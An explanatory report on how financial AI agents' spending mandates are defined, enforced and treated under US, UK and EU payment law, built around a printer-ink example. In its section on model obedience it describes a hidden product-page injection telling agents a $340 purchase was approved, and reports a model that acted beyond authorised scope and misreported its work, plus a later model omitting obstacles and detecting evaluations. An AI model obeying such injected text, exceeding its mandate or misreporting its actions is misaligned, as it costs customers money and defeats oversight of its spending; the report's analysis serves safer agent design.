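# Setting, enforcing and recording the mandate of a financial AI agent

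## What a financial agent's mandate is

A financial AI agent is software that uses a language model to pay, buy, transfer or invest for a customer, who may not see each transaction before it happens. Its mandate is the recorded, limited authority the customer gives it to act with their money. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords), points out that today's payment systems are designed for a person at the checkout and offer little support for authority delegated to software. Even so, Mastercard and the card issuers Cembra, Cornèrcard and Viseca carried out Switzerland's first authenticated purchase by an agent in May 2026, according to the Swiss lawyer Peter Ruggle. The agent chose something suitable for the customer, booked it and paid.

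Most of the difficulties already show up in a very small purchase. Suppose a customer tells an agent:

> Keep the printer in ink. Spend no more than $60 at a time or $200 over the next six months. Use shops I've bought from before.

The agent buys nothing that day. Five weeks later the black cartridge runs low. One shop in the customer's order history sells the manufacturer's own cartridge for $54, another sells a compatible one for $31, and the agent buys one of them. Within the limits the customer set, the agent chose the shop, the price, the brand and the day. It may do this several more times before the six months are up, without the customer checking any of the purchases.

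Yossif (2026) calls the moment of instruction T0 and the moment of action T1 in *Problem Statement*, a one-person draft that the internet's main standards body has not endorsed. The customer is absent at T1 by design. A shop or bank that receives the agent's request can usually confirm that the agent holds a valid login or payment credential. The credential shows that somebody gave the agent authority at some point, but not whether this $54 payment to this shop falls within what the customer approved. The agent could therefore become what programmers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its genuine authority for something the person who granted it never approved. Asking the customer again before every payment would prevent this, but it would leave little reason to have the agent.

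### Three degrees of delegation

Not every payment that involves AI has this problem. Ruggle separates three arrangements according to who decides and who pays.

In the AI-assisted arrangement, the software recommends a cartridge and the customer approves the purchase. In the AI-executed arrangement, the customer chooses a particular cartridge at a particular price, and the software places the order. Ruggle's example is a voice assistant that transfers 50 Swiss francs on command. He considers this legally unremarkable because a person made the decision and the technology only carried it out. In the agentic arrangement, the AI decides within a mandate and then pays. The printer customer has set up this last arrangement, and "financial agent" from here on means this kind of agent.

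According to Ruggle's analysis, a financial agent's mandate is different because one instruction grants both the authority to decide and the authority to pay. Someone who buys ink in a shop exercises both at once. The ink instruction separates them by weeks and leaves the deciding to a machine, so it needs limits on both. Its dollar figures restrict the paying, while "ink" and "shops I've bought from before" restrict the deciding.

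In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) use a slightly different scale of delegated authority. It runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes something outside the software. They treat persistence, meaning how long an agent's goals, credentials and obligations last, as separate from authority. An agent with permission to buy one cartridge this afternoon has the same kind of authority as an agent with the ink mandate, but the ink mandate lasts six months, during which prices can change, a shop can get a new owner and the customer can replace the printer.

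### What older mandates fix in advance

People have authorised payments before knowing the details for a long time, and banks have forms for it.

| Arrangement | What the customer fixes in advance | Who settles the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Payee, amount and dates | Nobody; the bank only executes |
| Direct debit | Payee and account; sometimes also amount and dates | The payee, who sends the bill |
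| Power of attorney | The representative and the kinds of act the representative may perform | The representative |
| Discretionary investment mandate | Objectives, acceptable risk and often the permitted assets | The investment manager |
| Financial agent's mandate | Limits on such things as amount, payee, purpose and period | Software |

Ruggle treats standing orders and direct debits alike, as instruments that fix the amount, payee and schedule and leave only a mechanical step for later. This description is slightly too strict for direct debits, since an electricity bill varies from month to month and the electricity company calculates the amount. But the payee is still a single named company collecting for a service that the customer already buys from it, and neither instrument lets anyone choose between products.

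The power of attorney and the investment mandate come much closer, because both hand over real discretion. But the person or firm that receives it owes duties to the customer and can be sued. Ruggle notes that an AI agent has no legal personality, so any duty to choose carefully has to fall on the bank, the AI company, the platform or another service provider, depending on what each undertook to do. A vague power of attorney can also work tolerably well if the representative is sensible and knows the family, but when the representative is software, the written terms have to be more complete. Ruggle's view is that the mandate alone will later have to determine whether the customer authorised a payment, which is a legal question with its own tests.

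### The parties and the terms

An agent's purchase involves six parties. The customer gives the mandate. The agent is the software that acts under it, and the agent provider is the company that runs the agent and usually chooses its language model. The merchant sells the ink. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's card or account details and releases what the agent needs in order to pay. A bank or card network then approves the payment and moves the money. One company may fill several of these roles, as when a bank offers its own agent.

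A constraint is one term of a mandate, written so that software can check whether a proposed action satisfies it. "At most $60 per payment" is nearly a constraint, but someone must still decide whether the $60 includes delivery. The $200 limit is a budget, a cap on total spending under the mandate, so checking it requires a record of earlier payments as well as the price of the current one. "Keep the printer in ink" is not yet a constraint, because a program can't test a shopping basket against it without knowing which printer, which cartridges and how low the ink must be before the agent reorders.

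Ruggle thinks institutions should have the customer define at least a ceiling per transaction and in total, a period of validity, a category of goods, permitted merchants where feasible, the payment instrument, and geographic limits where they matter. The three-sentence ink instruction covers most of this list, but it leaves out which card the agent may charge and whether a shop abroad is acceptable.

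Constraints also differ in what should happen when an action would cross them. Yossif calls a constraint "hard" if crossing it puts the action outside the mandate, and "escalating" if crossing it sends the decision back to the customer. The customer might want the $60 limit to be hard and the list of shops to be escalating, so that the agent asks about a new shop when every familiar one has run out. Asking the customer to decide on a single action in this way is called a step-up approval. Yossif warns that if the boundary is set badly, the agent either almost never asks or asks so often that the customer is back to approving every purchase.

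A verifier is any party that checks the mandate before acting on it, such as the merchant, credential provider, card network or bank. Yossif requires that a party other than the agent be able to work out, without consulting the agent, whether an action lies within the constraints, and that every verifier reach the same verdict on the same action under the same mandate. To make this possible, the mandate has to accompany the payment in a standard form, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both aim to provide. AP2, as Kaushik describes it, distinguishes an open mandate, which sets constraints before the transaction is known, from a closed mandate, which covers one finished transaction with its exact payee and amount.

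### Three ways a payment can go wrong

A limit breach is an action that violates a recorded constraint. For example, the agent might pay $74 for a cartridge, or buy from a shop the customer has never used. Payments that each look fine on their own can also add up to a breach. If the agent has spent $54, $58 and $55 and then places a fourth order for $48, every order is under $60, but the total of $215 exceeds the limit on overall spending.

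An unintended payment within limits satisfies every recorded constraint but is not what the customer wanted. For example, the agent pays $57 to a familiar shop for cartridges that fit the customer's previous printer. In a subtler example from Ruggle, a customer asks for the cheapest direct flight for at most 450 Swiss francs. The agent books a fare at 440 that the customer cannot change, when a flexible ticket cost 445. It followed the instruction exactly, but most travellers would have wanted it to spend the extra five francs. More checks at the moment of payment would not help, because the payment would pass them.

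A bypass is a payment by a route on which nobody checks the mandate. For example, one of the familiar shops may have stored the customer's card two years ago. The agent signs in to the customer's account there and presses "buy again", and the shop charges the stored card as it would for any returning customer. Neither the shop nor the bank receives the mandate. The agent may still have ordered the right cartridge at an acceptable price, $31. "Bypass" describes only the route, so a payment can be both a bypass and a limit breach. It needs a separate name because it defeats every constraint in the mandate at once, however carefully written.

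### Why limits cannot rest on the model's obedience

The simplest way to impose the ink mandate would be to put the customer's three sentences into the agent's instructions, give it a card number and trust it to comply. Nothing would then check the model's output before the card is charged. Ruggle expects disputes to begin with limits that appear in the customer's instruction but not in the contract or the technical permissions.

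One reason for distrust is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction. A product page might carry a line, invisible to human shoppers, telling purchasing agents that the customer has approved the twelve-pack at $340. Models have become much better at ignoring such text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on September 3, 2026, describes automated attacks that used third-party content to try to redirect the model. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which still leaves about 21 successes in 10,000 attempts. The rate in real commerce could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's automated attacker differs from a dishonest seller. But a hostile page costs its owner almost nothing to keep online, and the attack has another chance to succeed each time an agent reads it.

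The agent can also exceed its limits without being attacked. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had and had not done. For an agent with a card, inaccurate disclosure is at least as bad as acting without permission, since a customer who relies on the agent's own account of its spending may not learn that it exceeded its limit.

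Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that developers have to trade off staying within scope against what she called laziness, a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. The ink customer wants an agent that stays within scope and doesn't give up too easily. If the usual shop is out of stock, a good agent tries the other familiar shops before reporting failure, but the same persistence can lead it to a shop the customer never approved.

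This one episode is limited evidence, because the press reports give no failure rates, the tests were not about payments, and OpenAI caught the problem before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the released version of GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

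The next public release came on November 17, 2026, along with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*. According to the card's summary, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. So the worst of the scope problem may well be gone, while some of the trouble with honest reporting remains. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated, which makes good test scores harder to interpret.

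The sequence does show that obedience varies from version to version and does not always improve. GPT-6 Astra got better at staying in scope, GPT-6.1 got worse, and GPT-6.2 roughly recovered, all in under eleven weeks. The ink mandate runs for six months. An agent provider that kept up with OpenAI's releases would have changed the model underneath it once in that time, and twice if the testers had missed the problem with GPT-6.1. The customer's $60 limit should mean the same thing before and after such a change, which is possible only if something other than the model enforces it.

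Zhu and Cai find a similar imbalance in the research they review, where evidence that agents can do more things is generally stronger than evidence that anyone can authorise, verify and contain what they do. Even with a perfect verifier, the model would still have to get a lot right. The verifier can reject the $74 cartridge, but if the mandate does not name the printer, it cannot detect that the $57 one won't fit.

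## When an agent's payment counts as authorised

Suppose the agent breaks the customer's first limit and nothing stops it. It finds the right cartridge at a familiar shop and pays $75, although the customer allowed $60. The cartridge arrives and fits. When the statement comes, the customer asks for the money back.

Whether the customer gets a refund from the bank depends on whether payment law lets the bank treat the payment as the customer's own. Sometimes it does, even when everyone agrees that the agent exceeded the $60 limit. Whether the agent provider owes the customer anything for the overspending is a separate dispute, under contract and general law.

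In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin describes the dispute between customer and bank as "largely settled" in the United States. It says customers who give their credentials to another person or an AI agent are responsible for the resulting payments, unless the bank knew the customer had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The legal texts support much of this, but the details depend on the type of account the payment comes from.

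### Personal bank accounts in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. A transfer is also not unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the commentary, the customer is therefore "fully liable" if, for example, a relative or co-worker with such access exceeds the authority given.

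The ink customer seems to be liable on two separate grounds, because they gave the agent access to the account and they received a working cartridge. So a customer can be liable for a bank transfer even when the agent exceeded its instructions, at least if the law treats software like a co-worker.

The main legal uncertainty is whether a customer who uses an agent has given a person access to the account. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. This helps the customer less than it seems to, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably made the payment with it. If the agent provider made the payment, the provider is an organisation, and therefore a person, to which the customer gave access. When a bank or wallet issues a separate credential for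 the agent, the customer's best argument may be that the issuer, not the customer, gave the agent access. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade body of US retail banks, leaves open whether authorising an agent amounts to providing an access device.

Telling the bank about the $60 limit doesn't clearly help either. The commentary protects a customer who has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised, but it has no similar protection for one who wants transfers to continue below a certain amount. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law-firm note, traces the difficulty to a definition designed for cases where a consumer either authorised a transaction or did not.

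Goodwin goes a little too far in describing such a transfer as "presumed authorized". The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the statute makes the bank prove that a transfer was authorised, so a customer who denies ever connecting the agent can make the bank prove authorisation. This lends some support to the prediction in Lande (2026), *New Reg E Liability*, that AI agents will increase banks' liability dramatically. The association says the customer bears at most $50 of an unauthorised transfer if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days, leaving the rest to the bank. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the customer owes even that share only if the bank made the required disclosures beforehand.

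An attack on the agent can change whether a payment counts as authorised. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a third party initiated it after obtaining access to the account by fraud. This should protect a customer whose agent gives the card number to a hostile web page. The case is harder if the page instead tricks the agent into paying $75, because the customer gave the agent access to the account and the fraudster never had it.

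Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as of November 2026. In June, US Representative Bill Foster said he worried about legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

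### Credit cards in the United States

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which sets a different test. Its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

Actual authority is what the customer gave the agent, and implied authority covers what the agent reasonably needs to do the job. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider, such as the shop or the card issuer, could reasonably believe from the customer's own conduct. The $60 limit restricts the agent's actual authority, but it doesn't restrict apparent authority if the shop doesn't know about it.

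A US appeals court decided a very similar case in 1991, involving a pilot rather than software. Towers World Airways had allowed the chief pilot of its leased jet to buy fuel on a company card, except for charter flights, but he bought fuel for those too. The court held Towers liable because the fuel sellers had no way to tell the permitted purchases from the forbidden ones. The D.C. Circuit quoted Towers in a later case (published by FindLaw) about an employee's use of a company card, where it also had to consider whether she had apparent authority.

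So a mandate can matter in law even when it fails to stop a payment. If the $60 limit is sent with the payment and the shop can read it, the shop can hardly claim it believed the agent was free to spend $75. The customer could still be liable, because CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* makes cardholders liable when a person they authorised exceeds that authority, until they notify the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. A court would have to decide whether that comment applies when everyone in the transaction could see the limit. The comment also leaves state law to determine whether authority exists, so the answer could vary by state.

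If the agent had no authority of any kind, the customer would owe nothing, not even the usual maximum of $50. The CFPB commentary rules out liability when someone without authority orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card. But the customer has received an ink cartridge. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder took $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, because he had benefited. A customer who has already used the ink has benefited at least as clearly.

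Credit cards offer another way to get money back because a customer can, subject to conditions, raise against the card issuer any claim they have against the shop. This is one reason why credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists discussed this difference at a banking conference in November. But the credit card rule only helps customers who already have a claim against the shop, and a shop that delivered the advertised cartridge at the advertised price has probably done nothing wrong. Most states have also adopted a uniform law under which software can conclude a contract even if no human reviewed it. Goodwin expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim there was a delivery problem, with the merchant usually bearing the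 loss.

### Business transfers and agreed security procedures

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Their payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly the same form. Suppose the printer in the example belongs to a two-person office, and the agent orders a $75 bank transfer from the office's account.

New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* treats an order as authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. An order that fails this test can still be effective as the customer's, "whether or not authorized", if the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a code or a signing key. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed it in good faith. A transfer that breaches the agent's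 mandate may therefore remain unauthorised even when the office, as the customer, has to pay for it.

The bank must also prove that it complied with any recorded instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept. If the office told the bank in writing to reject the agent's orders above $60, a bank that sends $75 can't rely on the security procedure. The bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on. Even so, the office can give its bank a limit with legal force, whereas Regulation E clearly gives the household customer only a way to cut the agent off.

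Without such an instruction, the office is unlikely to get its money back. Under Code of Virginia's *§ 8.4A-203. Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, the bank must give up the payment if the customer proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone entrusted with its payments. An agent provider appears to be such a person. The customer must also prove that the order did not come from anyone who gained access using information from a source the customer controlled. If a criminal steals the agent's credentials from the office's computer, the office therefore bears the loss, whether or not it was careless.

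### Consent in the United Kingdom

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies authorising a payment, regulation 75 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment. Under the same regulation, a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation.

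The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with their credentials. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication (SCA) when legally obliged to, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. SCA checks the payer using at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

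Whether the ink customer authorised the $75 payment depends on when consent was given. If it was given at what Yossif calls T0, when the customer gave the mandate, it covered only payments of up to $60. The bank will prefer T1, when the agent went through the checkout. On that view, the agent consented for the customer to exactly $75, using credentials that the bank had agreed to accept. The 2017 Regulations don't specify which view applies to software. A customer who set the $60 limit only with the agent provider has the weaker case, since the limit was never part of the form of consent agreed with the bank.

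Regulation 79 may also help the customer. It entitles the payer to a refund of a payment made through the payee, as card payments are, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask for the refund. A mandate for "$60" is excellent evidence of what the customer expected, but the rule helps only if the authorisation happened at T0, because an authorisation at the checkout did specify the exact amount.

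The government has acknowledged the problem but hasn't proposed a solution. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), a consultation that ran from July 14 to October 6, says that the 2017 Regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In Question 15, the Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It has already committed to revoking the statutory rules on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can replace them with rules based on outcomes. This would give the FCA more room to accommodate agents but wouldn't settle who pays the extra $15.

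The FCA has been no more specific. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) quotes it as saying on March 31 that it would consider whether payments by agents need new or changed regulation. The Treasury promised details of how it will carry out its reforms after the consultation. On December 2, eight weeks after the consultation closed, Arzu Abbasova wrote that regulation had yet to catch up, in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security institute. She is concerned about fraud in which the criminal deceives the agent and never speaks to the customer.

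### Strong customer authentication in the European Union

EU law on consent and refunds is much the same, because the UK wrote its 2017 Regulations to implement the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Strong customer authentication (SCA) is what causes difficulty for agents. For an online payment, EU rules tie the authentication to one amount and one payee. The customer must see both before approving, and a change to either makes the approval invalid. If the customer approved each purchase this way, the $75 payment could not go through on an approval for $60. But an ink customer who gives the mandate in June doesn't know the amount or payee of a purchase in July, and the agent is meant to make that purchase without asking them.

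Most of the SCA exemptions in PSD2's technical standards fit this case badly. A bank may skip SCA for online payments of up to €30, but most of the customer's cartridges cost more than that. It may also skip SCA for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but the price of ink changes. The exemption for payees the customer has listed as trusted suits "shops I've bought from before" much better. However, it also removes the link to the amount, so the $75 payment would go through as easily as one for $54. If that payment later turns out to be unauthorised, PSD2 generally leaves the loss with the bank that did not require SCA.

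Another possible way to avoid SCA is to present the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), in which the merchant takes the money under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. PSD2 doesn't define the term, but the Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace much of PSD2, would. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, concluded that an agent's purchase doesn't qualify under the Council of the EU's version of that text. When a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer, who is the payer, has triggered the payment. Article 3(67) also requires the payer to give the mandate to the payee, and an agent's customer typically gives it to the agent. Article 91(2) lifts SCA only where the payment happens without any involvement of the payer.

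The mandate would still have gone to the wrong party even if we accepted the argument that the ink customer isn't involved in a purchase the agent makes five weeks after the instruction. Labelling the payment differently won't help either. The authentication message that a merchant sends to the card issuer has a code that could cover an agent's purchase, but, as Berryman points out, the code records only the sender's own description of the payment.

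The customer could instead give the shop a standing mandate, with SCA if they set it up online and their bank is involved. The ink customer would need a mandate for each familiar shop, and each shop would then trigger its own sales. That is much closer to an ink subscription than to an agent that compares prices. Berryman is a payments practitioner, and his reading doesn't bind courts. The text can also still change. The Council adopted its first-reading position on October 29, 2026, but the text was not yet law when he wrote on November 3, and the European Parliament's second reading comes next.

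### What the card networks add

Visa's and Mastercard's rules bind the banks and payment companies that use their networks and, through them, merchants. FBT Gibbons predicts that private rules like these will determine how agents' transactions are classified, authenticated and disputed long before courts or legislatures settle the law.

According to Mondaq's copy of the Goodwin note, Visa now requires companies that let users order through AI agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The note says Mastercard has also issued new rules or guidance, but gives details only for Visa. This is a law firm's summary, and the exact wording of the rules would matter in a dispute.

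On that summary, the provider should have blocked the $75 payment, since its controls were supposed to reflect a $60 limit. The network could penalise the provider for this failure, but the customer wouldn't get the money back that way. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks go beyond federal law by promising that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised transactions. The bank can still argue that this payment was authorised. The association also warns that an agent looking for lower costs may pay by newer methods, such as stablecoins, that lack the card networks' protections.

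Since the ink instruction doesn't name a card, the agent's choice of card may determine the customer's legal rights. The table shows who would bear the $75 before any claim against the agent provider.

| How the agent paid | Who bears the loss first | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| US personal account or debit card (Regulation E) | Customer | Whether giving software access counts as giving it to a person; who pays if an attacker only persuades the agent |
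| US credit card (Regulation Z) | Customer, if the agent had apparent authority | Whether a limit that the shop or issuer could read removes that authority |
| US business transfer (Article 4A) | Business; the bank if it ignored a recorded $60 instruction | Whether an AI agent can bind its user under the law of agency |
| UK account or card (2017 Regulations) | Bank, if consent came with the mandate; customer, if it came at the checkout | Which moment counts; what the Treasury and the FCA will change |
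| EU account or card (PSD2) | As in the UK; more often the bank if it did not require SCA | Which moment counts; the final text of the Payment Services Regulation |

Network rules can improve the customer's position in any of the card cases, but they do not decide whether the agent had authority.

### Who should bear the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with customers is that they chose to delegate and they alone know what they want. This approach treats the agent like the relative in the CFPB's example and protects the shop, which sold what the agent ordered and can't be expected to take back ink whenever a customer dislikes the agent's choice. But the analogy with a relative is weaker than it looks, because people lend a card to someone whose judgement they know, and they can ask that person for the $15. An agent's judgement can change with an update that the customer never hears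 about.

Putting the loss on banks has worked before. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E, which limited consumers' liability, with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Agents may need similar help, since only 24% of consumers in a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) would let an agent both shop and pay. Banks reasonably object that they would be insuring software they neither chose nor control, and PYMNTS reported from the November conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The objection is much weaker once the bank receives the mandate. If a bank can read that the shopper authorised $60 but pays $75, the mistake is the bank's, and Article 4A already treats it that way for businesses.

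The agent provider is best placed to prevent the breach, since it runs the software and can check a price against a limit before paying. At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Lukka (2026) reports in *BFSI Summit* that Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, would hold customers responsible if they failed to specify suitable limits, and the regulated company behind the agent responsible if the agent broke a clear mandate. Under that rule, the provider pays in the $75 case.

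At present, though, the customer would have to pursue the provider alone. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many people would bring such claims, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most terms of service. A loss of $15 would rarely justify a lawsuit. A workable arrangement would be for the bank to refund the customer when an agent breaches a recorded limit, then recover the money from the provider, much as card networks already move disputed payments between banks and merchants. The process for doing this does not yet exist. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, complained in September that dispute processes leave out some of the relevant parties, according to PYMNTS.

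Kamdar's rule is much harder to accept for payments within the limits. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider could reply that nobody mentioned it. The same dispute arises over the $57 cartridge for the old printer. Kamdar's rule would probably leave that loss with the customer, who never specified the printer, even if the provider's software never prompted for it.

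## Finding out what the customer wants and obtaining consent

The customer who received cartridges for an old printer never said which printer they owned, and the agent never asked. Someone has to find such gaps before the customer signs, and the main protocol leaves this to the agent. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent works out what the customer wants and then drafts the contents of the mandate. How it works out what the customer wants is outside the specification's scope. The agent then takes the draft to a trusted surface, a screen run by deterministic software rather than a language model, where the customer reads and approves it.

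The agent writes the first draft of the mandate that restrains it. A signature proves that the customer approved the text, but not that the text matches the request. If the customer says $60 but the agent drafts $80, and the customer approves it without noticing, every verifier will enforce $80.

In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes a blockchain system that treats a signed mandate as proof of the customer's intent. Acharya supports the proposal with argument rather than tests, and concedes that an agent could still behave undesirably within its permitted scope, leaving that risk to "careful mandate design".

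### From three sentences to a full set of terms

The procedure has six steps. The agent extracts what the customer said, lists what they left unsaid, asks about the gaps that could cost money, chooses restrictive defaults for the rest, shows them the result and obtains their approval.

The terms stated in the ink request are easy to extract: a limit of $60 per payment, a budget of $200, a period of six months, a purpose and a rule about shops. Listing the gaps is harder because the list has no natural end. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context together don't determine a single course of action. The ink request is underspecified in dozens of ways, most of which the customer doesn't care about, such as which day the agent orders. A question is worth the customer's time if the plausible answers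 lead to noticeably different spending or to a product they can't use, and if the agent has no default that would do little harm if wrong.

| Open point | How to settle it | Resulting term |
|---|---|---|
| Which printer? | Ask, suggesting the model from past orders | Only cartridges that fit the named printer |
| Are compatible cartridges acceptable? | Ask, giving both prices | Any maker, or the manufacturer's own only |
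| Which card? | Ask | One named card |
| Which shops count as "bought from before"? | Show a list for the customer to correct | The named shops, fixed on the day of approval |
| Does $60 include tax and delivery? | Default: yes | The shop charges at most $60 in total |
| May the agent take out a subscription? | Default: no | Single purchases only |
| Does a refund restore the budget? | Default: no | All payments count towards $200, even if refunded |

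It is worth asking the customer whether compatible cartridges are acceptable, because a wrong guess either way could be expensive. With $200, the customer can buy three of the manufacturer's cartridges at $54 each or six compatible ones at $31 each. Allowing only the manufacturer's cartridges costs a customer with no preference an extra $23 per cartridge, even though it seems like the cautious default.

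The agent doesn't need to ask whether the $60 limit includes tax and delivery. It can assume that it does, because wrongly including them does much less harm than wrongly leaving them out. If the agent wrongly includes delivery, it turns down a $57 cartridge with $5 postage and tells the customer why. If it wrongly leaves delivery out, the customer pays $62 after saying "no more than $60". The agent can likewise assume that subscriptions aren't allowed. The first $31 charge might satisfy every limit, but the shop could then take later payments that the agent didn't choose, possibly after the six months have ended.

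By default, a refund doesn't restore the agent's budget, which can block a later purchase. Suppose the agent buys three cartridges at $54 each and the customer returns one. The agent has $38 left instead of $92, so it can't buy another. But if refunds restored the budget automatically, the agent could spend money that a shop had promised but not yet paid back. It's better for the agent to stop and ask the customer whether to add the $54 back.

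"Shops I've bought from before" is the vaguest phrase. It might include a shop where the customer cancelled their only order, or one that a relative used on a shared account. On a marketplace, ten purchases from the same website may have come from ten different sellers. A sensible default is to count only completed orders, and to count the individual seller where the agent can identify one. The list of shops should also be fixed on the day of approval, or any one-off purchase during the six months would add another shop. Showing the customer the names matters more than perfecting the rule, because a customer can check four names in a few seconds.

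Restrictive defaults also make mistakes easier to discover. The customer notices when a term that is too strict leads to a question or a missed purchase, but may not notice a term that is too loose until the statement arrives. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, lets its shopping agent buy an option only if every listed feature matches the customer's preferences, and otherwise the agent buys nothing. That rule is probably too strict for ink, because letting the printer run out is also a failure.

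### Asking a few useful questions

Language models don't clarify ambiguous requests well by default. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often picked one interpretation and answered confidently. When instructed to clarify, they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore train a model to decide when to ask and how to ask together, with a separate reward for each. The first reward depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, and the second on how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the user has replied.

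Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent questioned a simulated user before starting a software task. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant material. Buying ink is simpler than writing software, so three or four questions should be plenty.

An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. A stated assumption does little harm in a research report because the reader can discount it. With payments, stating an assumption works only if the customer sees it before the money moves, for example as a default on the approval screen.

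Customers may also not know what they want yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that people can state any preference when asked, and argues that they form preferences with the help of questions, examples and explanations. For example, a customer who has never heard of compatible cartridges can't easily say whether they are acceptable, but can decide once the agent explains that another company makes one that fits, for $31 instead of $54.

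An agent should also ask about compatibility before it recommends products. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test for shopping agents, includes an impatient customer who needs speakers with a 6.35 mm connector. This customer confirms the requirement if asked, but becomes sceptical if the agent recommends products first. Similarly, an agent selling ink should find out the printer model before it mentions any price.

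Customers can't state all their preferences at the start. *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated shop with over a million products, includes preferences about unusual options that the shopper would be unlikely to think of unprompted, and wishes that no available product satisfies, so the shopper has to settle for an alternative. An ink agent will eventually meet both, perhaps when a shop replaces the usual cartridge with a two-pack. The shoppers in these tests are simulated, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how many questions a real customer will tolerate.

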